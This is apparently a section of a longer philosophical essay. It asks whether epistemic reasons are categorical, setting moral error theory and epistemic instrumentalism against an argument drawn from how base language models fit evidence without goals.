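A notice that a bridge is closed is an epistemic reason, a consideration that counts in favour of believing something. Some philosophers think that epistemic reasons are categorical, meaning that they apply to people whatever their goals. Others think that evidence gives us reasons only because accurate beliefs serve our goals. Most people who read the notice want something, if only to know the truth, so it is hard to tell whether their goals have anything to do with why they should believe it. A base model that fits its evidence without wanting anything seems to support the categorical view.

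Much of the interest in this question comes from ethics, where the existence of categorical reasons is more controversial.

### Companions in guilt

Moral error theorists hold that our moral judgements are systematically mistaken. Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, explains their argument with a stranger who is being cruel for no reason. Someone who judges this to be wrong thinks the stranger has a reason to stop, even if he enjoys the cruelty and local custom permits it. Moral judgements therefore presuppose categorical reasons for action, which error theorists think are too strange to exist, partly because it is hard to make sense of a demand that nobody makes.

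Terence Cuneo and other philosophers reply that this argument would also rule out epistemic reasons. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in guilt arguments*, describes the general strategy as showing that an argument against morality overreaches. In its simplest form, the reply has three steps:

1. If categorical reasons are too strange to exist, there are no categorical epistemic reasons.
2. There are some categorical epistemic reasons.
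3. So categorical reasons are not too strange to exist, and one can't dismiss moral reasons just because they would be categorical.

Wittwer gives an example of a reason that seems categorical in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*. Statistics on life expectancy support the belief that you will die before your 120th birthday, even if you desperately hope you won't. He also summarises a dilemma from Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) for anyone who denies that such reasons exist. If there is an epistemic reason to believe the denial, the denial is false. If there isn't, nobody has an epistemic reason to believe anything.

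In an earlier article, Cowie objected that this defends epistemic reasons on the ground that denying them is self-defeating. Denying moral reasons isn't self-defeating in this way, so the defence doesn't extend to them. And if epistemic reasons had no special feature like this, bringing them up would be pointless, because one could defend moral reasons just as well directly.

Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, replies that moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation. A fact can count in favour of a belief or an action. For example, we can say that a child's cries are a reason both to believe she is in trouble and to help her. If some instances of this relation exist, accepting more doesn't commit us to a new kind of thing. The only remaining objection would be that we should assume as few instances as possible. Cosker-Rowland considers this weak because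 following it would mean that much of what we think about morality is wrong.

The article supports this with an analogy. Suppose you know that your young daughter has correctly answered many questions about a remote island and that there is no explanation for it. You should no longer be confident that she will get the next question wrong, even though you should remain sceptical of fortune-tellers.

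Cowie's 2015 article responds by separating evidence from reasons. If a departure board shows that a train leaves at 8:25, error theorists can accept that the board makes that time more probable. They deny only that anyone has a categorical reason to believe it. If an epistemic reason is just this rise in probability, it isn't strange, but moral reasons don't seem to reduce to anything similar, so the comparison between moral and epistemic reasons fails. If it is something more, error theorists can deny that it exists. This should not trouble them, since they already deny that torturing innocent people is wrong.

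### Reasons that come from goals

Epistemic instrumentalists also reject categorical epistemic reasons, but they are not error theorists. They hold that evidence gives us reasons for belief, but only because of our goals. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic normativity*, argues that epistemic norms have the form "if you want this, believe in that way" and still apply to everyone. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* summarises the account as not requiring a desire for truth. Any desires will do, provided that the thinker uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits. A burglar and a doctor want different things, but both need to know what their options would lead to. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, which rejects the view, describes it a little differently, as the claim that everyone ought to want the truth because having it helps to satisfy any desire.

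The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that evidence also bears on what people should believe about matters they don't care about. Worsnip develops this objection with an example in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*. He has no interest in how many unicycles there are in Mexico City and no good reason to find out. But if he came across strong evidence that there are 5,327, he would have a strong reason to believe it, even though the belief wouldn't serve any of his goals. A general desire to believe truths would explain this, but many people don't have that desire, and anyone who did would also have a reason to go and count the unicycles.

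Instrumentalists can answer that following the evidence usually serves our goals, so we should do it every time. Worsnip replies that if only goals matter, it's unclear why one should follow the evidence when doing so clearly won't serve any. Instrumentalists can also answer that evidence about unicycles is a reason only in the sense that it would be one for somebody who wanted the truth. Worsnip objects that one could equally define "counter-epistemic" reasons for somebody who wanted to believe falsehoods, so this sense doesn't explain why ignoring evidence is a mistake. An instrumentalist might point out that almost everyone needs some true beliefs and hardly anyone needs false ones. That explains our interest in evidence generally, but not in evidence about unicycles.

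Cowie draws the opposite conclusion from similar examples. He thinks evidence about a trivial matter can support a claim's truth but gives nobody a reason to believe it. He doesn't expect this to convince philosophers who already disagree, and he calls the result a stalemate.

### The argument from language models

A base model might help break this stalemate. Cowie, Cosker-Rowland and Worsnip don't discuss language models in these works, and Hofweber and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether norms of rationality apply to such models. The following argument is therefore an inference from their ideas and not one that any of them makes:

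1. Pretraining brings a base model's probabilities into line with its evidence, even on subjects nobody cares about.
2. This doesn't require the model to want anything.
3. So a system can follow its evidence without serving any goal of its own.
4. If this is possible, evidence doesn't get its authority from goals.
5. So epistemic reasons are categorical.

The unicycle example fits this argument well. If a document gives the figure 5,327 and repeats it a page later, a good model will give that number a high probability the second time. Training rewards this just as it would reward predicting the dose of a medicine.

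The fourth step is the controversial one. Its best support comes from a point Worsnip makes about people. When we see strong evidence about the unicycles, we find ourselves believing what it supports, and no goal seems necessary. Worsnip thinks it would be odd if goals made evidence a reason for belief but played no part when evidence persuades us. An instrumentalist can always suspect that people have a hidden goal, such as curiosity or a wish to be right, but cannot suspect this of a base model if it has no goals at all.

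### Thermometers

An explanation of how something becomes accurate doesn't establish what counts in favour of believing. When a child has a temperature of 39°C, the fever causes a well-adjusted thermometer to show 39°C. The reading is reliably accurate, but the fever doesn't give the thermometer a reason to believe anything. *Are language models rational?* makes a related point about tracks in the snow. We can learn from them which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. Worsnip acknowledges that what moves us to believe doesn't by itself settle what reasons we have.

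A language model can do more with its evidence than a thermometer can. In the earlier two-coin example, the best predictor raises its forecast of heads from 0.5 to 0.82 after seeing one head, because that head is evidence about which coin it came from. This makes the model a better example of something that follows evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence gives the model a reason.

The improper penalty that favoured false certainty about "Canberra" would also teach a network to be certain of another head, even if the network had no goals. If accuracy learned without a goal showed that there are categorical reasons to be accurate, overconfidence learned the same way would show that there are categorical reasons to be overconfident.

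The evidence does support 0.82 and not certainty, but an argument based on that fact relies on what the evidence supports and no longer on the absence of goals. It is also uncontroversial that evidence can support a claim regardless of anyone's goals. Worsnip points out that instrumentalists rely on such facts too, and Cowie's error theorists accept them in the case of the departure board. The disagreement is over whether this support gives a thinker a reason for belief, and the model's training doesn't settle that.

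### Other people's goals, and low loss

Even if the model has no goals, an instrumentalist could say that its forecasts should be accurate because its developers want them to be, just as a thermometer should be accurate because its owner wants to know the temperature. This explanation applies even to the unicycles, since developers can't foresee every question and so have an interest in accuracy on almost any subject.

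Pretraining isn't an example of accuracy with no goal behind it, because the developers have goals. But instrumentalism, at least as Kornblith defends it, bases epistemic reasons on the thinker's own desires. Developers may want a model to be accurate without the model wanting to be, just as a teacher may want a pupil to learn geometry without the pupil wanting to. Some instrumentalists hold instead that people's epistemic reasons come from the aims of groups they belong to. On that view, the thinker needn't personally have the goal, but a base model is hardly a member of the company that trained it.

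Low loss need not be a goal of the trained model. The model can have a low loss without trying to lower it, just as a soap film settles into the shape with the smallest surface without wanting a small surface. If everything that a process minimises counts as a goal, then soap films have goals too, and the claim that reasons depend on goals means very little. Low loss also doesn't meet Kornblith's condition, because a base model can predict the next token without using beliefs to weigh its options.

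If low loss did count as a goal, it would sometimes favour forecasts that go against the evidence. Worsnip imagines an angel who offers to make all your other beliefs true if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting would serve the goal of having true beliefs, and it might be sensible to try to believe it. But he thinks the belief itself would still be irrational, because the offer isn't evidence about arithmetic.

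Pretraining can involve similar trade-offs. In the earlier example, a small model had to use a single probability of "harmless" for a common snake and a rare one, although the right figures were 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The table compares two choices.

| Probability of "harmless" | Expected loss, common snake (nats) | Expected loss, rare snake (nats) | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
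| 0.82 | 0.350 | 1.563 | 0.471 |

Training favours 0.82, which moves the forecast for the rare snake further from what the evidence supports. If low loss were a goal that gave the model epistemic reasons, the model would have an epistemic reason to think the rare snake is probably harmless. This is a problem for treating low loss as the goal. It also weakens the first step of the argument from language models, because pretraining doesn't bring a limited model's forecast into line with the evidence on every subject.

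### Arational or irrational?

Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster *arational*, because norms of rationality don't apply to it, and a person with contradictory beliefs *irrational*, because the norms do apply and the person violates them. They also note that people sometimes call a system rational merely because it does what it should. In that sense, any base model that predicts text well is rational. They are interested in a stricter sense, which depends on whether the system's behaviour comes from internal states such as beliefs in the right way.

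If purely pretrained models have no beliefs, they can't have reasons for belief, so their accuracy is not evidence that such reasons are independent of goals.

Training might instead give some of a model's states the function of being accurate, so that they are defective when false. That still wouldn't be enough to give the model reasons. A heart that pumps weakly is defective too, but it has no reason to pump harder. Worsnip makes a similar point about basketball. A shot can be successful or skilful, but that doesn't mean the player had a reason to take it.

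Worsnip thinks that beliefs are different because a claim can merit belief, just as a growling tiger merits fear. The fear is fitting even if the tiger can smell it and so is more likely to attack. On this view, evidence gives reasons to anything that has beliefs, whether or not it has goals. But Worsnip argues for this view by comparing belief with attitudes such as fear, hope and regret, and the example of a base model adds nothing to that comparison.

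A base model could still be a test case if it had beliefs but no goals. Suppose it is given twenty independent, credible reports that a bridge is closed and still represents the bridge as almost certainly open. If Worsnip is right, the model is irrational. On Kornblith's account, the norm has no force for a system that doesn't use beliefs to weigh costs and benefits, so the model is merely faulty, like a broken thermometer. The example shows where the two views differ, but people would probably judge it according to the view they already hold.

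Even if the argument from language models worked, it might not help to defend moral reasons. Cowie notes that, on a common view of motivation, people can form a belief without any relevant desire but can't act intentionally without one. Many error theorists also think that a reason must be able to motivate. Together, these assumptions rule out categorical reasons for action but not for belief. A base model that responds to evidence without wanting anything would fit this contrast, since it would show something like belief without desire but not action without desire. A defender of moral reasons could deny that reasons must be able to motivate, but as Cowie says, this would attack error theory directly, without needing the comparison with epistemic reasons.

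### If accuracy began as a means

One could also argue the opposite. If accuracy began only as a means to survival in humans and to predicting text in models, then perhaps evidence gives us reasons to believe something only because accurate beliefs serve our goals.

This doesn't follow either, because the history of an ability doesn't determine what counts as using it correctly. People may have learned to multiply in order to trade, but 7 × 13 is 91 even for someone who never trades.

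A more serious challenge concerns our beliefs about reasons themselves. Wittwer discusses an argument inspired by the philosopher Sharon Street, according to which we believe that wishful thinking is irrational and that past experience is a guide to the future because such beliefs helped our ancestors survive. We can explain this without appealing to any facts about what we have reason to believe. We should then deny that there are such facts, by Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't believe in things that explain nothing. Language models may seem to strengthen this argument, because we can explain why a trained network raises its forecast of heads to 0.82 by citing the coins, the text, the penalty and the workings of the network, without citing any reasons for belief.

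Wittwer answers that the argument undermines itself, because it uses Ockham's razor, a claim about what we should believe, to reject all epistemic facts. An argument of the same form against moral facts doesn't have this problem, since one can reject moral facts and keep the razor. Wittwer concludes that one can't defend moral facts against this particular argument by comparing them with epistemic reasons.

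His answer is weaker against instrumentalists. He considers reading the razor as advice for people who want true beliefs about what exists, which would not require a categorical reason. He rejects this reading because the error theorists he has in mind already accept categorical epistemic facts. Instrumentalists don't accept them, so they can use the razor as advice without contradiction. But reading the razor this way wouldn't explain why evidence about unicycles should matter to someone who has no interest in them.
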